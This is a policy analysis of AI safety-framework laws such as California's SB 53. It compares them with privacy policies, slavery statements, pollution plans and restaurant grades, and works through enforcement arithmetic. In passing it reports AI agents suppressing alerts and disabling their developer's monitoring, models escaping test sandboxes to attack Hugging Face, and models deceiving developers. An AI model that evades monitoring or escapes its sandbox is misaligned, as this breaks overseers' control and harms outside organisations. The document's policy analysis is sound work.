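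This use of frameworks gives companies a reason to be cautious in what they write as well as in what they do. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That citation might make another company's lawyers reluctant to approve such a report. But silence would not remove the risk of a lawsuit. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, and even if OpenAI had published nothing, the attorney general could still have subpoenaed its records.

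## Disclosure and self-written plans in other industries

Governments relied on disclosure and self-written plans long before they applied either to AI. Privacy policies, hygiene grades in restaurant windows, corporate statements about forced labour and plans to cut toxic pollution have existed long enough for researchers to study how companies responded. The results range from clear improvement to widespread non-compliance.

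### Privacy policies and broken promises

The United States had no general federal privacy law when websites began collecting personal data in the 1990s. Most large sites still published privacy policies, and they decided for themselves what to promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of sharing members' data in ways the company had promised not to.

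California later turned this into a duty much like the one in SB 53. Since 2004, state law has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy and comply with it. The law lists topics the policy must cover but lets the company decide how much data to collect and share.

The FTC settled nearly all of its privacy cases, but Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that companies study the settlements for guidance, and that this has made the settlements more influential than almost any American privacy statute. They also argue that the FTC does more than enforce promises, contrary to the common view. The settlement terms they catalogue include comprehensive privacy or security programmes, assessments by independent professionals, and notice to the FTC of changes that affect compliance. A company that broke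 one narrow promise could therefore come under broad duties that it could not remove by rewriting its policy.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) analysed about a million privacy policies from over 130,000 websites. Over two decades, the typical policy doubled in length and became a full school grade harder to read. Policies also consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. A longer, harder policy is not necessarily a vaguer one, and some of the growth probably came from new legal requirements and new uses of data. But a company that fears a deception case has a reason to write that it "may share information with trusted partners", since almost nothing it does will break that promise. Developer B's promise to "consider appropriate measures" is similarly hard to break.

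The FTC responded by relying more on its authority over "unfair" practices. In 2005 it accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of an unfair practice because weak security had exposed customers' card details, without alleging that BJ's had promised better security. *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection* (Hartzog and Solove, 2014) describes how the hotel company Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD then challenged the agency's powers. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority over unfair data security in Wyndham's case. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order against LabMD because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do.

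LabMD's victory suggests that general law may not make up for a company's weak framework. An agency that relies on a general standard doesn't have to depend on the company's own vague wording, but its order may then be too vague to enforce. A judge who found against OpenAI in California's lawsuit might have similar difficulty drafting an order about safe testing.

Few users read privacy policies, so the policies mattered mainly because the FTC read them and could impose costly obligations on companies. The evidence for the FTC's influence is mostly legal. It shows what the agency demanded and what companies' lawyers paid attention to, but not how many privacy violations the settlements prevented.

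### Statements about forced labour

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires disclosure to readers who have almost no power to act on it. Section 54 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. A business can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The Act suggests six topics for the statement, including risk assessment and staff training, but requires none of them.

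Campaigners, investors and journalists were supposed to read the statements and put pressure on companies with poor ones. The only formal remedy was for the government to ask a court to order a company to publish. It had never done so by 2019, when three parliamentarians, Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, reviewed the Act. They estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

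The quality of modern slavery statements was poor even among large companies under close public scrutiny. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates corporate reporting, published a study of 100 companies listed in London, produced with the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner and Lancaster University. About one in ten companies had no statement, and most of the others gave readers little help in judging whether their measures worked.

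The 2019 review recommended abolishing companies' option to report that they had taken no steps, making the six topics compulsory, and setting up a central registry so that people could find the statements. It also proposed penalties rising from warnings to fines and the disqualification of directors. The government opened a registry in 2021. In 2024, after nine years of experience with disclosure, a House of Lords committee recommended a substantive mandate under which large companies would be required to investigate their supply chains and take reasonable steps to deal with what they find.

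Companies and criminals hide forced labour, so researchers could count statements much more easily than victims. The studies show that the duty produced weak disclosure, but not how much forced labour it prevented. It may have prevented more than the statements suggest if writing them led some companies to check their suppliers for the first time.

SB 53 avoids some of these faults. It requires frameworks to cover certain topics, it imposes fines, and it applies to so few companies that it would be obvious if one published nothing. But it does not ensure that the frameworks are good, as Developer B's framework shows.

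### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

The best evidence for self-written plans comes from American factories. In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Coglianese and Nash (2006) recount in *Management-Based Strategies* that by the end of the decade a campaign group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals. To avoid the bans, industry negotiated a state law that required factories to write plans but not to carry them out or meet any target. Fourteen states eventually had broadly similar planning laws.

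In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in the 14 states with planning laws to those elsewhere. Plants subject to a planning law had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a chemical.

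The comparison between states matters because pollution was falling nationwide. A 1986 federal law already required plants to report their toxic releases publicly, and total reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. In a simple before-and-after study, much of that decline would have looked like an effect of the planning laws. Bennear instead tested whether releases fell more in states with planning laws than in states without them.

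The study has some limits. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have had other policies or public pressures that also reduced pollution. Pounds released are an imperfect measure of harm, because some chemicals do far more damage per pound than others. Plants also reported their own releases, so they could seem cleaner by reporting less. Bennear partly addressed this concern by examining whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals.

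*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, adds to the doubts about self-reported data. It explains that better monitoring can make reported pollution releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

Coglianese and Crum argue for requiring AI companies to manage their own risks. As evidence, they cite Bennear's result and a fall in food poisoning after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They caution that good results are never guaranteed, and that plans may need audits and continual updates to keep companies' risk management from getting worse over time.

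The factory evidence suggests that managers sometimes find improvements simply because a law makes them look. This is encouraging for SB 53, which also makes companies follow their plans, as Massachusetts did not. A developer that had never assessed the risks of using its models internally might find some cheap precautions once it had to look.

But the factories had advantages that AI developers lack. Using less of a toxic chemical can save a factory money, while an AI safeguard often uses computing power or delays a release. Factories also had a simple public measure of their results. Coglianese and Nash describe managers who were shocked to learn from the first federal reports that their companies were among the worst polluters, then set goals and began monitoring. AI executives have no comparable figure for learning that their company's models pose twice as much catastrophic risk as a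 rival's.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades became the standard example of disclosure that works. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants had not posted the results in their windows.

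*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records, sales-tax data and hospital admissions, and found that the restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Admissions fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The effect was nearly the same in cities that let restaurants choose whether to display the card, though owners there may have expected display to become mandatory.

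The hospital result had a large influence on policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result and were designing a randomised trial of grades in and around Seattle. They found that hospital admissions there varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles data to find out why the fall had seemed so clear there.

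A study of hospital data from 1983 to 2009 found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before Los Angeles began grading restaurants on hygiene. Reported salmonella cases in Los Angeles fell from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, they fell from 24.8 to 11.0. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to contaminated eggs from one large ranch.

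Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders as a comparison, since clean kitchens should not affect ulcers. But they assumed that food-borne illness and these disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. The table shows Ho and colleagues' estimates for 1995 to 1999, converted into approximate percentages.

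| Method and comparison | Change where display was compulsory | Change where display was optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, applied to Los Angeles | −27% | −24% |
| Original method, applied to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades | −24% | −27% |
| Corrected method, Los Angeles against the rest of California | −18% | −14% |
| The same, with a second common food-borne infection added | −10%, not statistically significant | −10%, not statistically significant |
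| Corrected method, Los Angeles against the rest of Southern California | 0% | +6%, not statistically significant |

The second row is the most damaging. The original method found a benefit from grades in places that had not introduced them. (The first row differs from Jin and Leslie's 20% because Ho and colleagues organised the hospital data slightly differently.)

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness still fell in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. This is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Spillovers would also do little to explain why salmonella cases fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998 but only 20% in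 Los Angeles.

The critics have the better case on illness, but the grades may still have had a health benefit. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that sounder methods lacked the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the grades probably did change where people ate and how restaurants scored, but nobody has shown that they kept people out of hospital.

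Egg producers responded to the outbreak with salmonella testing, vaccination and the same kind of hazard plans that meat plants use. Ho and colleagues think this programme probably contributed substantially to the decline. Some of the improvement credited to restaurant grades may therefore have come from producers' own safety plans.

Later evidence supports the finding that customers respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

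### How much of this applies to AI developers

| Disclosure | Who mainly read it | What readers could do to the firm | Could researchers count the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy policies | FTC staff, and few users | Bring a case and impose lasting duties | Frequent, but hard to trace |
| Slavery statements | Campaigners and some investors | Mostly criticise | Frequent, but hidden |
| Pollution plans | Managers and state-authorised planners, with the public seeing only the releases | Withhold certification of a poor plan | Yes, by the weight of reported releases |
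| Restaurant grades | Diners | Eat somewhere else | Partly, because few cases reach hospital |
| AI safety frameworks | A few experts, journalists and officials | Criticise, or seek fines for broken promises | No, because the catastrophe has not happened |

Restaurant grades did the most to change customers' behaviour, but they are the least like an AI safety framework. County inspectors grade all restaurants against one standard, while an AI developer writes its own standard and usually runs many of the tests itself. The Los Angeles law made public the results of adequacy checks that the government was already doing, whereas under SB 53 developers must publish documents that nobody has to check for adequacy.

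Diners also protect themselves when they avoid a dirty restaurant, but a customer who switches from Developer B to Developer A is no safer from a pandemic that someone starts with B's model. The customer might even prefer B if its models are cheaper or refuse fewer requests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market mechanisms provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents in general. Insurers could read disclosures more critically than customers do because they would have to pay for some of the damage, but Trout concludes that regulation by insurance would need government intervention to work well for frontier AI.

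Large customers might have more influence than individuals. Coglianese and Nash describe how Ford told its main suppliers to adopt an international standard for environmental management by 2003, and a supplier that wanted Ford's business had little choice. A bank or a government department could make similar demands of an AI developer, though it would probably care more about its own data than about the risk of someone using the model to build a bioweapon.

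Few people read AI frameworks, but a small group of specialists can read every leading developer's, whereas nobody could carefully read a million privacy policies. The Midas Project needed only days to find the possible breach of OpenAI's framework. But these specialists can threaten a developer with legal trouble mainly when it has broken a definite promise. AI frameworks are therefore most like privacy policies before the FTC began to rely on unfairness, and developers have the same reason to word them cautiously.

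Disclosing results can also backfire. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that report cards on heart surgery had made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI developer that must publish its test results might similarly choose tests that its models are likely to pass.

AI differs most from all four cases in how hard it is to measure whether a law works. Suppose the industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a new law halves it. The chance of a century without a catastrophe would then rise from about 37% to about 61%. A hundred quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had worked. Ho and colleagues struggled to measure an effect even on salmonella, which put over 200 people in Los Angeles hospitals every year.

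The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. It advises regulators to choose the type that suits the hazard, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it. For AI, a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it requires little expertise from the regulator, which is an advantage while that expertise is scarce, but it also leaves the regulator with little basis for judging whether the risk has fallen.

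The closest precedent may be the American rules on chemical accidents. According to Coglianese and Nash, chemical plants in the United States had over a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have been as disastrous as the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Because legislators knew about these near misses, they could act before a comparable disaster happened in the United States. In 1990, Congress required large plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen, and write and implement a plan to prevent one.

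AI regulators could also count near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, weights being stolen or safeguards failing under attack. Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory, central AI equivalent of the anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots. California will collect little of this evidence because SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly.

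## Proposals to require specific safety measures

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI wanted California to require monitoring of models in training, and the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws wanted developers to agree on a common pace. Others thought governments should learn more from disclosure before prescribing much. The federal government opposed state rules, but in June it had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

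### What ARI finds missing from SB 53

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a detailed case for stricter rules in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI accepts SB 53 as a first step but argues that Congress should not copy it.

| Missing from SB 53 | ARI's complaint | What ARI wants in a federal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Officials depend on news reports, tips and suspicion to learn of a breach | Checks by third parties |
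| Standards | A weak commitment is enough, and a company can drop a strong one by publishing a new policy | Duties like those in New York's June 2025 bill, plus minimum measures set through an agency |
| Updating | Congress can take years to amend a law, even when its members agree | Agency power to change which models, developers, topics and incidents the law covers |
| Emergency response | A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it | Legal authority for federal experts to plan and respond |

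ARI claims that a company could comply by writing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This is slightly overstated, since SB 53 requires some threshold and some kind of review. But a company could set the threshold so high that these requirements would make little difference.

States have since narrowed two of these gaps. Illinois added an audit requirement, though the audit covers only compliance, and New York gave its new office some power to write rules. None of the three states has closed the other two gaps, and New York dropped the release ban that ARI had cited as a model.

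ARI's proposal for agency standards partly addresses the concern that regulators don't know enough to write rules, because the agency could start from the best practices in companies' own commitments. A framework that combined the best parts of existing ones would score about three times as high as the median framework on Stelling and colleagues' scale. A minimum standard built this way would be far stricter than the typical framework, but at least one company would already have promised each part of it. However, companies might promise less if they expected their best ideas to become compulsory.

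### OpenAI's request and the charge of self-interest

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, a month after disclosing its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no other major lab had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for attempts to breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

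Both requests are for specific safeguards that would apply regardless of what a developer promised in its framework. However, the proposed definition of an incident is narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent disabling its own developer's monitoring.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, when OpenAI was arguing for fewer state rules, it wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

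If the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. The charge is stronger for a rival that has just crossed that line, because OpenAI had already begun building the monitoring and security it was asking for. A mandate would cost OpenAI little extra while its rivals caught up. But any rule that makes careless companies copy careful ones will benefit the careful ones, which is part of the reason to have it. OpenAI's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the rule is good. Legislators would do better to check that it doesn't require methods that only OpenAI uses.

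OpenAI's record gives some reason for suspicion. It opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political committee with no spending limit, that is trying to override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*).

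### National standards and a way to pause

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) went much further. In this September essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, applying only to the few companies that build the most capable ones. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. If a model broke through an organisation's security and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information, its developer would have to notify the organisation promptly in writing.

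Lehane concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and wants public standards instead. He also asks governments to establish shared safety thresholds at which development should slow or stop. In August he had told the Guardian that a national law should include a pause mechanism and that he expected Congress to act in early 2027.

A pause mechanism needs a trigger, someone to decide whether a model has reached it, and a condition for resuming. Lehane's essay specifies none of these, though OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals on pacing "soon". Who decides could matter more than how the trigger is worded. For example, OpenAI had already promised to halt development at its own Critical threshold, but then itself rated one of the models that attacked Hugging Face below that threshold.

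Press coverage made OpenAI's request sound firmer than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the rules OpenAI wanted. Under such a gate, a model must pass a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends before it can be used more widely. A compulsory gate would have been the strictest item on the list, but Lehane's essay does not clearly call for Congress to impose one on every developer. The essay describes a gate that OpenAI adopted for its own Astra model.

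The conditions that trigger a requirement are also hard to define. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count. Companies do this every day, so a broad definition might cover most of their research, but a narrow one might be easy to avoid.

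### A pact between developers

On September 4, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois state representative Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state laws, published an open letter urging the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, with independent third parties verifying compliance (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They stressed that the framework would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

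Anthropic said it withdrew its promise to pause because a company that stops alone may only fall behind. The proposal addresses this problem with a verified pact, under which each company would know whether its rivals had also slowed down.

But developers would not have to join such a pact. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The hypothetical Developer B could stay out, or join and bargain for terms as weak as its own framework. Lorica adds that coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition. A pact might still give legislators a useful model, since developers would have had to agree on what to measure and let outsiders check it.

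In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argues that AI leaders should look for their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Wheeler takes the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Wheeler is right on this point, because a purely voluntary pact does little about a developer that refuses to sign.

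### The case for disclosure first

Sceptics of mandating specific safety measures worry that technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, that regulators know too little, that bad rules are hard to repeal, and that companies will treat the rules as paperwork.

**Changing technology.** John Bailey's report for AEI relies on the objection that the technology keeps changing. This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Lorica is cautious about regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but he supports concrete security requirements for training environments, much of which he calls "basic hygiene". He is less convinced by a proposal to make developers release a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Public use might not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's training systems.

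Even rules requiring basic safety hygiene can become outdated. If California had required every developer in 2025 to run dangerous tests in a sandbox with restricted outbound connections, OpenAI might have complied and its models could still have escaped through the service for downloading software. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. A rule requiring developers to prevent models from reaching outside systems without permission would have stayed useful longer than one describing the sandbox.

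**Regulators' knowledge.** Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI. This shortage would be most serious for approval before release, because officials would have to judge every model. It would matter less for a duty of care, because a court hears experts from both sides. Disclosure laws also need informed readers who can notice what a framework leaves out. California has started to recruit people with this knowledge. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, now works at the office that receives the state's incident reports.

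Private testers could supply some of the missing expertise, but Lorica warns against following the example of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage investments received top ratings. He prefers a model closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests how products fail and has independent standards.

The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues describes an evidence dilemma: acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The International Center for Law & Economics argues for applying existing laws while gathering evidence, to preserve the "option value" of waiting, meaning the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. This benefit is largest when a mistake is hard to reverse, as some regulatory costs are. But a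 catastrophe is even harder to reverse, so the same reasoning can favour acting early.

Waiting also makes sense only if useful information arrives in the meantime. SB 53 was supposed to provide that information, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face attack, but even the EU does not require an independent investigation.

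Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They call SB 53 a critical first step but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They disagree with ARI largely about order. Singer and colleagues would build up evidence and verification before choosing further rules, while ARI wants a federal law to include standards from the start.

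A disclosure law can also lock in mistakes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 but objects to its fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall outside the law. California can correct its threshold fairly easily, but Congress might not correct a similar one in a federal law.

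The Reason Foundation argues that disclosure requirements can lead to box-ticking, a complaint critics usually make about detailed rules. Large developers must send California regular summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed, and these could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn. The foundation warns that if this happens, legislators might turn to more burdensome rules.

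A monitoring mandate could also become a formality if a company installed a monitor and nobody read its alerts. Lehane's notification duty would be harder to reduce to one, because the victim might detect the attack independently, as Hugging Face did, and ask why it had received no notice.

Another group of sceptics would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks that rules for domestic uses are broadly feasible but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing it in frontier models.

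AB 1864, a California bill that Lehane endorsed, is a practical version of this approach for biological weapons. It would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, which could stop some attackers even if Developer B's model had helped them. The bill would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has deployed it in any sector.

### Voluntary access and export controls

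Federal AI policy under President Trump began with deregulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a shift in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said the White House was studying an order to have companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe".

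The order that Trump signed in June, Executive Order 14409, was weaker. It invites developers to give the government access to models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls it the first federal review framework for frontier AI. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

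On June 12 the government went beyond requests and used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system, arguing that a company can hardly treat a government request as optional after seeing officials shut off a competitor's product. However, the government has not required every developer to obtain permission, and export controls are poorly suited to stopping a domestic release, so the comparison with licensing seems to describe the pressure on companies more accurately than it describes the law.

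A proper licensing law would also specify what applicants had to show. Under the present arrangement, Developer B could lose access to its market without learning which safeguard would have satisfied the government, and so could a careful company. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. A Washington Examiner op-ed favors CAISI's voluntary testing over a licensing system, out of concern that licensing would harm the industry. Voluntary testing works best when companies want to cooperate, and Developer B may not want to.

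### Bills that would override state law

In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also asked Congress to preempt, or override, state laws it considers burdensome. The Senate had already rejected a sweeping form of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

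Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower proposal in 2026, the draft Great American AI Act. It would block state laws for three years if they specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be most at risk of being blocked. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, so California could probably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI.

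In exchange, the draft would create a federal requirement for companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with some stronger provisions. Companies would have to report some serious incidents even if nobody had been hurt, although the draft doesn't require them to report models that deceive their developers. Companies could be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a company that broke its framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million.

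The most important addition is a review of whether each large developer's measures are adequate to address catastrophic risk. Within a year, and then every six months, the developer would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess this and its compliance. CAISI's director could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident. The developer would hire its own verifier, as banks hired rating agencies, but a verifier that was too lenient would risk losing its licence.

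The draft is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The Future of Privacy Forum describes fines for violations and ways to share findings with enforcers, but it doesn't mention a general duty to withdraw a model that a verifier considers inadequately protected. If embarrassment were the only consequence, Developer B might accept it.

For states that worry about B, giving up their own laws for three years might be worthwhile if they got a serious adequacy check in return. But negotiators might keep the preemption and drop the verifiers, as California's legislature dropped its audit requirement in 2025. The country would then have a law close to SB 53, and states could not strengthen it until the three years ended.

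Congress has not passed the draft. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the Congress elected in November to want stricter rules, but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto and hopes the result will be a light-touch law. CSIS observes that in the states, too, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. This is good evidence of what governors will sign, but not of which laws reduce risk.

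### Five designs for one weak framework

Legislators have several options between SB 53 and a full licensing system. The table shows how five designs would apply to Developer B, which has promised only to "consider appropriate measures." Developer B wants to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and outside testers have broken the model's filter.

| Design | Closest example | What B would have to do | What B might still get away with |
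| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum content for frameworks | The EU's Code of Practice | State a measurable threshold and the safeguards that go with it | Choosing a very high threshold |
| Outside check of adequacy | The Great American AI Act draft | Defend the broken filter to a qualified reviewer | Releasing the model anyway, if a bad review has no legal effect |
| Named safeguards | OpenAI's request to California | Monitor its models in training and improve its security | Releasing the model behind the broken filter |
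| Duty of care | SB 1047 | Take the precautions that a court would consider reasonable | Gambling that nobody will sue in time |
| Approval before release | No US statute, though the June directive came close | Persuade an official before releasing the model | Using the model internally, if the rule covers only release |

OpenAI's request would not affect B's release, because it addresses models that escape during development, while the danger from B's model comes from customers who ask it for help. A different named safeguard, such as a filter that a specified group of testers has failed to break, would cover this release. Legislators who choose named safeguards therefore need a separate one for each danger, and will miss any dangers they haven't thought of.

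Rules on the minimum content of safety frameworks could bind a developer more tightly if the law set the threshold. An agency might require every framework to commit the developer to withholding any model that can meaningfully help a novice until its safeguards pass an outside test. The agency would then have to defend that threshold and keep the test up to date.

The proposals also differ in how much they would burden a careful company. Developer A, which already promises to halt until its safeguards work, would have to change little under a duty of care, though it would face some legal uncertainty. An adequacy check would require it to pay the reviewer's fees and spend some staff time. Requiring approval before release could delay A as much as B, particularly if the agency had too few experts to tell quickly which had the better safeguards.

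## When a self-written framework binds: the cases compared

A developer under a law like SB 53 chooses how specific a promise to make when it writes its framework. When a model later crosses a threshold and the promise becomes expensive to keep, the developer chooses whether to keep it. Both choices depend on what breaking the promise would cost, and simple arithmetic shows how large that cost would have to be for the framework to bind.

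### Keeping a promise or paying for breaking it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a similar decision for companies that handle personal data in India. A company complies if

k < p(F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, F is the fine, L is the damage to its reputation, and p is the chance that a breach happens and leads to punishment. In the paper's example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year and the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, so a 3% chance of punishment is enough. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

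Fines under the American AI laws are far smaller relative to the cost of complying. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has revenue of $10 billion a year, or about $833 million a month. Its framework requires it to hold back a new model until a safeguard works. Getting the safeguard to work would take a month, and the delay would cost the firm 10% of that month's revenue, about $83 million.

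Under SB 53, the firm would pay at most $1 million for one violation. Even if it were certain to pay, it would be $82 million better off breaking its promise. It would also have been better off breaking its promise under the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of the bill, or the $30 million maximum that New York dropped. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million. The expected fine would then exceed the cost of the delay if the firm thinks it has more than about a 28% chance of paying. If the firm expects a fine of half the maximum, that chance has to exceed 56%.

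The result depends heavily on the cost of the delay. If the delay cost only 1% of a month's revenue, about $8 million, New York's $30 million fine would be enough at the same 28% chance, but SB 53's $1 million fine would still be too small. A single SB 53 fine can therefore enforce only promises that cost less than $1 million to keep, such as publishing a summary of test results.

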